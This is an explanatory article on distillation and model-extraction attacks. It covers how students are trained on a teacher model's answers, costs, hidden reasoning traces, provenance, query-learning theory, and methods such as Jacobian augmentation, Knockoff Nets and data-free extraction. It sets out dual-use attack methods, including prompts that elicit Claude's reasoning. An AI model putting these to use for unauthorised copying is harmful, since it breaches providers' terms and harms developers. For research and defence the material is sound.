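# Training data drawn from the model being copied: imitation attacks, extraction and provenance

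## Teachers, students and what it means to copy a model

A person with access to a language model can send it several thousand questions, save the answers, and train a second model on the questions and answers. The second model tends to answer as the first one does. Researchers call the first model the teacher, the second the student, and the procedure distillation. It requires only an ordinary account, not access to the teacher's code or the machines that run it, and it can be cheap. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, put the price of 10,000 answered questions from GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, at $173.28.

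The saved answers are synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model. Trainers usually use them for supervised fine-tuning. They start with a student that can already handle language and adjust its parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its behaviour) to make the teacher's answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The teacher can also help here by writing the tasks or scoring the attempts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, alleges in its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that outsiders have used Claude in all of these roles.

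Distillation with permission is routine. The same post notes that leading laboratories distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to generate the training material for a set of compact models. An imitation attack is distillation without permission, meant to reproduce the teacher's behaviour or its signals. The training step can be identical, but an imitation attack lacks the provider's consent and often breaches its terms of service. Companies also follow such terms less strictly than the wording suggests. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and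 added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies."

### From compression to extraction

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. *KDFP* (2026), a technical paper on the method, credits its introduction to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 used large models to produce synthetic data for training small classifiers. The name came nine years later from three researchers at Google, according to the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015). In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed that a classifier's output contains more information than its top answer. A classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and such small probabilities show how the teacher generalises. They therefore trained the student on all of the teacher's probabilities,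 after an adjustment that enlarged the small ones. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors was trained without any of the usual protections against overfitting. The researchers also trained a student on images that included no 3s. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had corrected its bias against that digit. The student had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of a 3 that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

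Hinton and colleagues worked with their own models, but Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied what an outsider could do with a model that answered queries for a fee. By then, Amazon, Google, BigML and others let customers train models online, and some let the owner of a model charge other people for predictions. Most of these services returned a confidence value with each answer, which was enough to recover a simple model completely. A logistic regression, for example, computes the probability *p* of a "yes" from *d* input numbers **x** by the rule ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = **w**·**x** + β, where the only parameters are the *d* weights in **w** and the constant β. Each query and its confidence value give one linear equation in these parameters, so *d* + 1 queries are generally enough to solve for all of them. The researchers copied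 a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries. The copies matched the targets on every input tested, though the researchers had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts. Without confidence values, they could still reach more than 99% agreement for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

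The term model extraction comes from this second line of work and covers any attempt to recover a model's function or parameters through queries. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Gong and Li (2025) use the term more broadly, to include attempts to recover a model's training data or hidden prompts. Imitation attacks fall under what they call functionality extraction.

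### Three aims

Copying a model can mean achieving any of three results, which differ greatly in difficulty. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them for classifiers.

The least demanding result is equal accuracy on a task, where the student gives the right answer as often as the teacher does. Fidelity requires the student to give the same answer as the teacher, right or wrong, so a correct answer reduces fidelity when the teacher is wrong. If a teacher answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, a perfect copy also scores 90, while a student that got all 100 right would disagree with its teacher on ten. Recovering the teacher's parameters is more demanding than either.

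A student can come close to its teacher's accuracy with few of the teacher's answers. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, a teacher that read house numbers from photographs was right 97.4% of the time. A student given the teacher's answers on 250 images reached 95.8%, although it also learned from the rest of the teacher's training images, without labels.

High fidelity was harder to achieve. The same researchers trained copies of a classifier of clothing pictures, giving themselves every advantage, including the teacher's exact training set-up. The copies agreed with the teacher on only about 93% of ordinary test images, and the teacher itself was about 90% accurate. Even when the researchers fixed the random starting values and the order of the training examples, leaving only small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic, agreement reached only 93.7%. On inputs altered to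 fool the teacher, it was between 65% and 74%. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the inputs used to measure it are known, because a student can agree closely with its teacher on ordinary inputs but much less on unusual ones. These were small image models. How to measure fidelity is less settled for language models, because their answers are long and the same model may word an answer differently on a second try.

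In a common type of network, queries alone cannot recover the exact parameters, because many different sets of parameters produce the same behaviour. One can multiply all the numbers feeding into a unit by a positive constant and divide all the numbers leading out of it by the same constant without changing the network's outputs. The most an attacker can hope for is therefore a model that agrees with the teacher on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for networks with a single hidden layer, given very precise numerical outputs. When Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reviewed the earlier methods in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), nobody had come close to doing the same for a large language model. Those methods could not handle text as input, or the size and more complicated components of language models. Carlini and colleagues did recover the final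 layer of two older OpenAI models, up to equivalences like those above, and the width of the internal representation in a third. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

None of this protects a model from imitation, because an imitator has little need for the parameters. A firm that wants a coding assistant only needs a student that is accurate on coding tasks. The student can have a different architecture and size, and can give better answers than the teacher. Fidelity matters to someone who needs to reproduce the teacher's peculiarities, for example to find inputs that will get past a teacher used as a spam filter, or to produce text that passes for the teacher's own. Even then, the student has to match the teacher only on the relevant inputs and features. The underlying idea comes from Hinton and colleagues, who proposed thinking of a model's knowledge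 as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of parameters. On the legal question, Sokhansanj thinks "theft" is the wrong word for distillation because it leaves the teacher's weights and source code where they are.

### What comes back with the answer

How much a student can learn from one question depends on what the teacher's owner reveals, which is at least the text of the answer. *SODA* (2026), which introduces a new distillation method, treats text-only access as normal for proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Researchers call training with this access black-box distillation, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses as the standard approach.

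A student can learn much more from a teacher's token probabilities than from its text alone. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The text shows only the token the model picked, while a student with the probabilities can also learn which alternatives the teacher nearly picked and how it ranked them. This is Hinton's method applied to text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the same training formula covers both cases, and that it reduces to ordinary fine-tuning when the student has only the text. Some commercial interfaces used to return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and the attack by Carlini and colleagues relied on that feature.

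Models that reason before they answer also produce a valuable reasoning trace, the intermediate working that precedes the final answer. Owners have become less willing to show it. *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and that the Claude 4 models return a summary. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting now returns the raw trace, and the newest models omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it. The customer receives an encrypted copy of the full trace to send back in later turns, but cannot read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, under which customers can request a summary and see a count of the hidden tokens they pay for, but cannot see the raw reasoning. Open-weight models, whose developers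 publish the parameters, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full trace from the company's open-weight models, a feature that its hosted models do not offer.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much these levels of access matter. They used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher, because its traces are open, and trained two small students on its outputs for about 10,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of problems each student then solved on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, a harder set from physics, chemistry and mathematics.

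| Training material | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, JEEBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student as released) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers only | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Training on answers alone barely improved the Llama student and made the Qwen student worse. The researchers suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it for MATH500 and that further training on bare answers undid some of that tuning. Training on full traces produced large gains in three of the four columns, but the Llama student still got worse on a coding test.

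Training on summaries of the reasoning helped slightly when R1 was the teacher, but hurt when the teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, whose summaries are typically about a quarter of the length of its hidden reasoning. The Qwen student solved 27.6% of JEEBench after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone and 1.6% after training on its summaries and answers. A summary describes some steps without working through them, and a student that imitates it may learn to do the same. Anthropic uses a separate model, not the teacher, to write its summaries. Zhang and colleagues go on to argue that an attacker can make up much of the loss from a hidden trace by other means, which would make hiding it a weaker defence than these results might suggest.

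What attackers see in practice is uncertain. Sokhansanj finds no evidence that anyone distilling commercial models has obtained full hidden traces or token probabilities. Anthropic reports prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. The resulting trace may be useful for training, but it is not necessarily the reasoning that produced the answer.

### Provenance

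Disputes over copying depend on provenance, meaning where a thing came from and the evidence for it. One question is whether a model wrote a piece of content and, if so, which model. Another is what went into making a model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, treat the second question as whether one model derives from another, and try to answer it by comparing the two models' outputs. Answering one question does not settle the other, since proof that Claude wrote a paragraph does not show whether any student trained on it.

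A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer places in a model's outputs so that a detector can recognise them. A fingerprint is a pattern, natural or planted, that an investigator can use to identify a particular model or its outputs. Imitation can make both less reliable, because a student that has learned its teacher's pattern may write text that a detector attributes to the teacher.

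## Why a model can supply training data without limit

A student model learns its teacher's patterns, including any watermark, from examples, and the teacher can generate as many examples as the imitator can pay for. The supply has no natural limit because a language model produces answers by a rule, normally with a random choice at every step, rather than retrieving them from a fixed stock.

### One answer is one draw

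At each step of an answer, a program picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model has just computed, and it stops when it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*₁|*x*) × *p*(*y*₂|*x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃|*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

If a teacher starts its answer to a prompt with "Yes" 70% of the time, and follows "Yes" with a comma 80% of the time, then 56% of its answers begin "Yes,". Each time the prompt is sent, the teacher makes new random choices, so sending it a thousand times gives a thousand independent draws from the same distribution *p*.

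### What the student minimises

The student has its own distribution, *q*, and can compute *q*(*y*|*x*) for any answer, whoever wrote it. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student to reduce the average of −log *q*(*y*|*x*) over the training answers. This quantity, the loss, is about 0.1 for an answer to which the student gives a probability of 90%, and 4.6 for one to which it gives 1%. When the answers come from the teacher, the average over all possible answers to a prompt is

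*L* = −Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) log *q*(*y*|*x*).

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, proposed this objective for machine translation. Adding and subtracting log *p* splits it in two:

*L* = −Σ *p* log *p* + Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*).

The first term is the teacher's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its answers are. The student cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student and teacher give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. So when the teacher is fixed, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the divergence, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

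A teacher that answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise has an entropy of 0.611. A student that answers "yes" half the time has a loss of 0.693, so its divergence from the teacher is 0.082. If the student answers "yes" 70% of the time, its loss falls to 0.611 and the divergence to zero. At 90%, the loss rises to 0.765, even though the student gives more probability to the teacher's more likely answer.

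An imitator can't add up the loss over every possible answer to an open question, but it can estimate the loss by sampling. If it collects answers from the teacher and averages −log *q* over them, it gets an unbiased estimate of *L*, meaning one that is correct on average. The teacher's probabilities affect this estimate only through how often each answer appears, so the imitator needs only the text. Kim and Rush mentioned this option but took a shortcut and trained on the single most probable translation that a search could find for each sentence.

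An imitator with only the teacher's text cannot tell how much its copy could still improve, because the teacher's entropy is unknown. A loss of 0.693 could come from the poor copy above or from a perfect copy of a teacher that outputs "yes" and "no" equally often.

In this direction, the divergence KL(*p*‖*q*) heavily penalises a student that gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. A student with too little capacity may respond by spreading its probability too widely, according to *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023). One alternative is to let the student write the answers and use the teacher's probabilities to correct each token. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) compared teacher-written and student-written answers, using Llama models with 8 billion parameters as teachers and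 1 billion as students. Averaged over three reasoning tasks, the best accuracy was 73% with teacher-written answers and 72% with student-written ones, though student-written answers helped on harder versions of an arithmetic task. In both arrangements the student had access to the teacher's full probabilities, which an imitator with text-only access does not get, but the comparison still suggests that an imitator loses little by using teacher-written answers.

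### Fresh answers and reused ones

A fixed dataset gives a less reliable target. Suppose an imitator has saved ten answers to the yes-or-no question and eight of them are "yes". Repeated training on these ten moves the student towards 80%, even though the teacher's figure is 70%. The problem is worse with long answers, because almost every saved answer is unique. The student can then overfit, reducing its loss by memorising the saved answers and assigning too little probability to others that the teacher was just as likely to give. Training on ten thousand new answers corrects both errors, and the imitator can use each new batch first to test the student on unseen text and then to train it.

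A developer can put the same question to a teacher model a million times and sample an answer each time. Human writing is also a sample from some distribution, but a developer who has used up the available text cannot go back to its authors for a million more samples.

Fresh answers help only if they are independent. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, work out the difference for an imitator who collects *T* answers through each of *K* accounts. In the simplest version of their problem there are no prompts, and the loss on any one answer cannot exceed a ceiling *B*. With *n* independent answers, the gap between the student's average loss on those answers and its true average loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

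2*R*ₙ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*).

Here *R*ₙ measures how easily a model of the student's type can fit random noise in *n* examples. For many types of model, *R*ₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, and so does the whole bound. If every answer is independent, *n* is *K* × *T*. If all the accounts receive the same *T* answers, *n* is only *T*, which makes the bound about seven times as large with 50 accounts. The ceiling *B* is a real restriction, because −log *q* grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. The bound also limits only overfitting, so a student can still have a poor loss on both old and new answers.

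### Counting the answers

Entropy gives a rough count of the different answers a teacher can produce. For example, the uncertainty about each next token might average 0.3 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms), which is about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 91% and 9%. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 300 nats. A typical answer then has a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰, so about e³⁰⁰ such answers, or 10¹³⁰, make up most of the total probability. A machine that collected a billion answers every second for a billion years would have about 3 × 10²⁵.

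The inputs to this calculation are illustrative, and some questions allow far fewer replies. A request for the capital of France may produce only a handful. But measurements from translation show that the number of possible outputs grows quickly, even within a sentence. When Kim and Rush had a model translate between German and English, the output found by a simple search accounted for an average of only 1.3% of the probability. The five best outputs from a wider search accounted for 2.8%.

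The number of different answers a model can give also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each token is chosen. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token. Each prompt then has only one answer, apart from small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic, and any further variety has to come from new prompts, which a model can also write. Temperature zero also changes what the student is trained to copy. If the teacher gives "yes" a 70% probability, it will answer "yes" every time, and its answers won't show the other 30%.

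### More strings, less news

Most of the 10¹³⁰ answers differ from one another only in wording or in the order of their points, so they don't teach 10¹³⁰ different things. Each answer contains 300 nats (about 433 bits) of unpredictability, but this comes from the random choices made during sampling, which carry no information about the teacher. A teacher with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 16 gigabytes, and no number of answers can reveal more than 16 gigabytes of information about it.

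Long before that limit, each new sample improves the imitator's estimate less than the one before. To estimate how often the teacher says "yes", an imitator counts the "yes" answers among *n* samples. The standard error, the typical size of the mistake in such an estimate, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*), which is 0.046 for 100 samples and 0.0046 for 10,000. Making the estimate ten times as precise therefore takes a hundred times as many samples, and another tenfold improvement in this one number would take a million.

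Rare behaviour is even harder to find by repeating the same prompt. If the teacher gives a certain answer once in a million tries, 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including it. A different prompt may bring out that behaviour every time, so asking varied questions is usually more useful than collecting many answers to the same question.

Someone copying a teacher model wants to learn whatever the teacher does, mistakes included. A familiar objection to synthetic data, that a teacher's text cannot contain anything about the world that the teacher lacks, is therefore not a problem for the copier, though it is a serious one for a developer who hopes to build a model better than the teacher. KL(*p*‖*q*) reaches its minimum when the copy's distribution *q* equals the teacher's distribution *p*, whether or not *p* is right about anything.

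An imitator who cares more about accuracy than fidelity inherits the teacher's mistakes unless an outside check, such as running the code the teacher wrote, removes them. Even so, the teacher's answers only have to contain something the student lacks to be useful for training.

### What theory proves about learning from queries

A student may still be unable to find the right *q* in a reasonable time, because some distributions seem very hard to learn even from unlimited examples. For example, suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then one more. The last bit records whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd, except that the model flips it 10% of the time. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can work out the secret positions from such strings. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*,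 use this puzzle, known as noisy parity, to show that learning even a simple class of language models from samples alone is intractable in the worst case.

The puzzle becomes easy for someone who can choose the first 100 bits. They set the first bit to 1 and the others to 0, have the model generate the last bit a few dozen times, and check whether it is usually 1. Repeating this for the other 99 positions reveals the whole secret. This is why the theorems about copying language models assume a learner who can choose the beginning of the text.

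Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved one for models that are simple in a particular way. They consider strings of fixed length *T*, written in an alphabet of *O* characters. Each possible cut between a beginning and a continuation defines a table with a row for every beginning and a column for every continuation. Each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank *S* if, for every cut, all the rows are weighted sums of the same *S* or fewer rows. In effect, *S* numbers summarise everything about the beginning that affects the continuation. Hidden Markov models, an older and simpler kind of language model, have this property.

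In each query, the learner supplies the beginning of a string and receives one random continuation. Liu and Moitra's algorithm uses a number of queries and a running time that are polynomial in *S*, *O*, *T* and 1/η. With probability 1 − η, it produces a copy within η of the original in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of strings. The copy can then generate any number of new strings without further queries to the original. A polynomial can be very large, so the theorem doesn't give a practical estimate of the queries or time needed.

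The algorithm keeps a small set of representative beginnings for each length and expresses every other beginning as a combination of them. To generate text, it updates the combination after each character. Small errors in these updates could compound until the output was useless. The algorithm prevents this by replacing the combination at every step with the closest valid one, as measured by KL divergence. This correction let Liu and Moitra drop a restrictive condition that earlier work had needed.

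Modern language models do not satisfy the low-rank assumption. Two different passages of ordinary text have almost no plausible continuations in common, so no row of the table is close to a combination of the others. Golowich and his colleagues found much more structure when they replaced the probabilities with logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, which equal the logarithms of those probabilities up to a constant at each step. In five small open models, from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families, a low-rank table approximated the table of logits well. The quality of the approximation followed nearly the same curve as they enlarged the table to about 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations. An untrained OLMo model lacked this structure, so the structure seems to develop during training. They also proved that if a model's logit table has a rank of exactly *d*,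 a learner can build a close copy of the model with a polynomial number of queries, as long as each query returns the logits for every possible next token.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the proof to models whose logit rank is only approximately low, as is the case for real models. The extended proof requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank *d* increases, in proportion to 1/*d*ᶜ for some sufficiently large constant *c*. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the researchers found that the error fell in proportion to about 1/*d*⁰·¹. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times higher. The theorem therefore does not cover the model they tested, although they consider the theorem's assumptions a plausible description of modern models. They also ran a simplified version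 of the algorithm on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The copy produced a story about a baby bear that included the nonsensical clause "he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

These proofs also depend on more access than a customer normally has. Sampled text cannot replace the logits in this method. Suppose two models both choose token A practically every time, but one gives token B a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰ and the other 1 in 10²⁰. No feasible number of samples would distinguish them, yet their logits differ greatly, and an algorithm that adds and subtracts logits can turn that into a large difference in the output. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial services which return scores typically give them for only the top 5 or 20 tokens. For a small Qwen3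 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the tokens outside the top 20 held 17.6% of the probability on average.

Copying a useful skill can be much easier than meeting the standard in these theorems. Nie and colleagues trained that Qwen3 model on school mathematics, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to pass the improvement on to students that started from the model as it was before this training. A student trained on the teacher's top scores for the text of mathematics questions recovered 12% of the gain, one trained on all the scores recovered 56%, and one trained on solutions written by the teacher recovered 96%. The plain text of the solutions helped more than complete scores on the questions because only the solutions showed the teacher working through a problem. Sharing a starting point with the teacher probably made the student's task easier, and the model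 was very small, with 0.6 billion parameters.

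## Where the questions come from

Nie and colleagues had a stock of school mathematics questions to put to their teacher. Other imitators may have no such stock, and they cannot train on an answer without the input that produced it. Early research on this problem mostly concerned classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list, often with a probability for each label. To copy a classifier, the attacker has to find or make the inputs.

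Nobody can try every possible input. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28 with 256 shades, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and nearly all of them look like television static. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried training a student on random noise labelled by the teacher. The student failed to learn, probably because noise is so unlike the inputs the teacher was built for. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, did somewhat better. Their copy of a digit classifier, trained on noise, was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the teacher. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the figures were 38.3% and 88.7%. Guessing among ten labels would score about 10%, so the teacher's answers to noise contain some information, but not enough for a good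 copy.

### Building inputs with the teacher's help

One alternative is to start with noise and improve it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes a privacy attack that determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attack required imitations of a shopping classifier, which took 600 yes-or-no entries, one for each product a customer might have bought, and sorted customers into 100 shopping styles. The attacker knew this format and could see the classifier's probabilities, but had no real records.

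Their method, a form of hill-climbing, starts with a random record and a chosen class. At each step it changes *k* randomly selected entries, queries the teacher, and keeps the new record unless the teacher's probability for the chosen class has fallen. The number *k* starts at 128 and halves after ten rejections in a row, to a minimum of 4, so the search makes large changes first and small ones later. Once the chosen class has the highest probability of any class, and that probability is above 20%, the method adds the record to the training set with a chance equal to that probability. Otherwise it keeps searching.

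The researchers produced 30,000 records this way, using an average of 156 queries for each, or about 4.7 million in all. When they trained their imitations on these records, 90% of the records that the privacy attack picked out were training data, compared with 94% when they used real records. But the attack found only 53% of the training records, down from 99%. It did worst on rare shopping styles, each of which made up less than 0.6% of the teacher's training data. The teacher was trained on too few examples of these styles to classify them with high confidence, so the search had little to guide it. Shokri and colleagues also warned that the method might fail on high-resolution images, where the space to search is far larger. Their results measure the success of the privacy attack, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the imitations matched the teacher.

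An attacker who knows how often customers buy each product can skip the search and fill in each entry of a record at random, using those frequencies. The researchers made 187,300 records this way without querying the teacher, and 80% of the records the attack then picked out were training data.

A few realistic examples make the search much cheaper. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and they needed only the teacher's labels, without probabilities. They trained a first student on the labelled digits and then used it to work out which new pictures to send. For a picture **x** that the teacher had labelled *c*, they computed how the student's score for that label, *F*꜀, would change with each pixel, and moved every pixel by a fixed amount:

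**x**′ = **x** + λ · sign(∂*F*꜀(**x**)/∂**x**).

The step λ was 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. A table of such derivatives is called a Jacobian, so the method is known as Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. Computing the derivatives requires no queries to the teacher, because the attacker has the student's parameters. The teacher then labels the new pictures, the attacker retrains the student on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. The set doubles every round, so 100 digits became 6,400 pictures after six rounds.

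This formula raises the student's score for the existing label. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) gives a version that increases the student's error instead, moving the picture towards a point where the label might change. Papernot and colleagues found that switching periodically between positive and negative steps produced a better copy than always stepping in the same direction.

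Their teacher was a digit classifier that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service, and it was about 95% accurate. The student that began with trackpad drawings reached only 67.0%, and another that began with 150 images from a standard test set reached 81.2%. The researchers wanted to find slightly altered images that the teacher would misread, and the students were good enough for this, though neither would have made a good replacement for the teacher. The teacher misread 79% of the images they altered using the first student and 84% of those they altered using the second.

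The method has trouble with larger problems. Students copying a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign reached 71.4% accuracy with 1,000 starting images and 60.1% with 500. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence against copying, notes that students made this way are much less accurate than those from other attacks. Doubling the number of images also takes more queries each round, so Papernot and colleagues suggested altering only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in later rounds. An attacker who starts with 100 images, doubles three times and then adds 400 images in each of three more rounds sends 2,000 queries, compared with 6,400 if all six rounds were doublings.

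### Borrowed pictures

The inputs can be unrelated to the teacher's subject. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) sent image classifiers random pictures from an unrelated collection and trained students on the probabilities the classifiers returned. A classifier of bird species has no correct answer for a picture of a lorry, but it still returns a probability for every species. The student learns from these probabilities, much as Hinton's student learned about 3s from pictures of other digits.

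The copies worked well even when student and teacher had different architectures. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to choose which pictures to send next, which reduced the number of queries in some settings. They reported that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes the attack as simple and very effective, and says it needs only thousands of queries.

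The low price depends on the student's earlier training. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examines the attack, the student starts as a publicly available model already trained on other images, and the teacher returns its complete list of probabilities. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports that a student with a different architecture from the teacher's did well, provided both models had already been trained on other images. Such a student can already recognise edges, textures and shapes, so it only has to learn from the teacher's answers which of them matter for the task.

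Borrowed pictures are also easy to notice. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and looked at the highest probability it gave any class for each query. That probability was usually high for ordinary test images but tended to be much lower for pictures from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, and for pictures made by Jacobian augmentation. The owner of a classifier can watch for low confidence, although an honest customer's unusual picture may also produce it.

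Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a test attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs it on several datasets, giving 60% of each to the teacher for training and 20% to the attacker for queries. The attacker's inputs therefore come from the same source as the teacher's training data, which makes the problem easier than the one Orekondy and colleagues studied.

### Searching for disagreement

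An attacker without any pictures can train a third model to make them. This model, the generator *G*, turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. The teacher *T* and the student *S* both classify the image, and the attacker measures the gap *d* between their answers. Training adjusts the student to shrink the gap and the generator to widen it:

min over *S*, max over *G*, of the average over *z* of *d*(*T*(*G*(*z*)), *S*(*G*(*z*))).

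The generator is trained to produce images on which the student's outputs differ from the teacher's. Once the two match on one kind of image, training shifts the generator toward images where they still differ. Training then corrects the student with the teacher's outputs for those images. In principle, this continues until the student matches the teacher on everything the generator can produce. Researchers call this data-free extraction.

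To adjust the generator, the attacker has to know how the gap would change if each pixel changed. Part of that depends on the teacher, whose parameters are secret. The attacker can estimate it by adding a small random change ε**u** to an image **x** and querying the teacher again:

slope in direction **u** ≈ [*d*(**x** + ε**u**) − *d*(**x**)] / ε.

Each extra query gives the slope in one direction, and a colour image of 32 pixels by 32 has 3,072 independent directions. Attackers settle for a rough estimate from a few of them, but they still need many queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021), Truong, Maini and colleagues reported a student with 99% of its teacher's accuracy on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, after 2 million queries. On CIFAR-10, which has more varied pictures, they reached 92% after 20 million queries, or 400 for every picture in CIFAR-10's training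 set. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi used the same approach in *MAZE* (2021) and reported students with 90% to 99% of their teachers' accuracy. At an illustrative price of $1 per 1,000 queries, 20 million would cost $20,000, compared with $30 for the copy made with borrowed pictures.

An earlier attack, described in *Adversarial Imitation Attack* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020), avoided the estimates. It used only the teacher's label, and trained the generator to change real images so that the student would give a different label. The teacher's label enters the calculation as a fixed number, so the attacker can work out how to adjust the generator from the student alone. The attack still took roughly 17 million queries, because it began with 9,500 real images and sent a version of each to the teacher about 1,800 times.

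The student did, however, pick up many of the teacher's peculiarities. Zhou and colleagues used it to alter CIFAR-10 pictures so that a classifier would misclassify them. When they used one standard technique, the teacher misclassified 97% of the altered pictures. The figure was 99% when they worked directly with the teacher's parameters, but only 47% when they used an independent model trained on the same data as the teacher, so similar training data doesn't explain the student's success.

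### Pictures and articles on request

By 2025, an attacker could use a ready-made image generator. Ye and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the names of the teacher's classes, which providers usually publish. For each class in CIFAR-10, they prompted Stable Diffusion XL for a single object of that class "in a realistic style, with a clear background". They reduced the pictures to the right size, sent them to the teacher and discarded any that it assigned to a different class.

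The remaining pictures were too clear and typical to make a good training set. Ye and colleagues therefore took a picture from each class and added increasing amounts of random noise until the teacher's label changed, collecting a batch of noisy copies at each level. This gave them examples close to the boundaries between classes. Finally, they removed outliers by comparing the teacher's probabilities for each example with the averages for the other classes.

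For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 250 generated pictures and 6,000 noisy copies per class. Generating the pictures took about ten hours with free software. In a separate comparison, adding noisy copies raised the student's accuracy from 67.2% to 80.6%. Accuracy also rose from 71.5% to 82.3% as the number of generated pictures per class increased from 150 to 300. For two text classifiers, the researchers used a $20 monthly subscription to have GPT-4 write news articles and film reviews.

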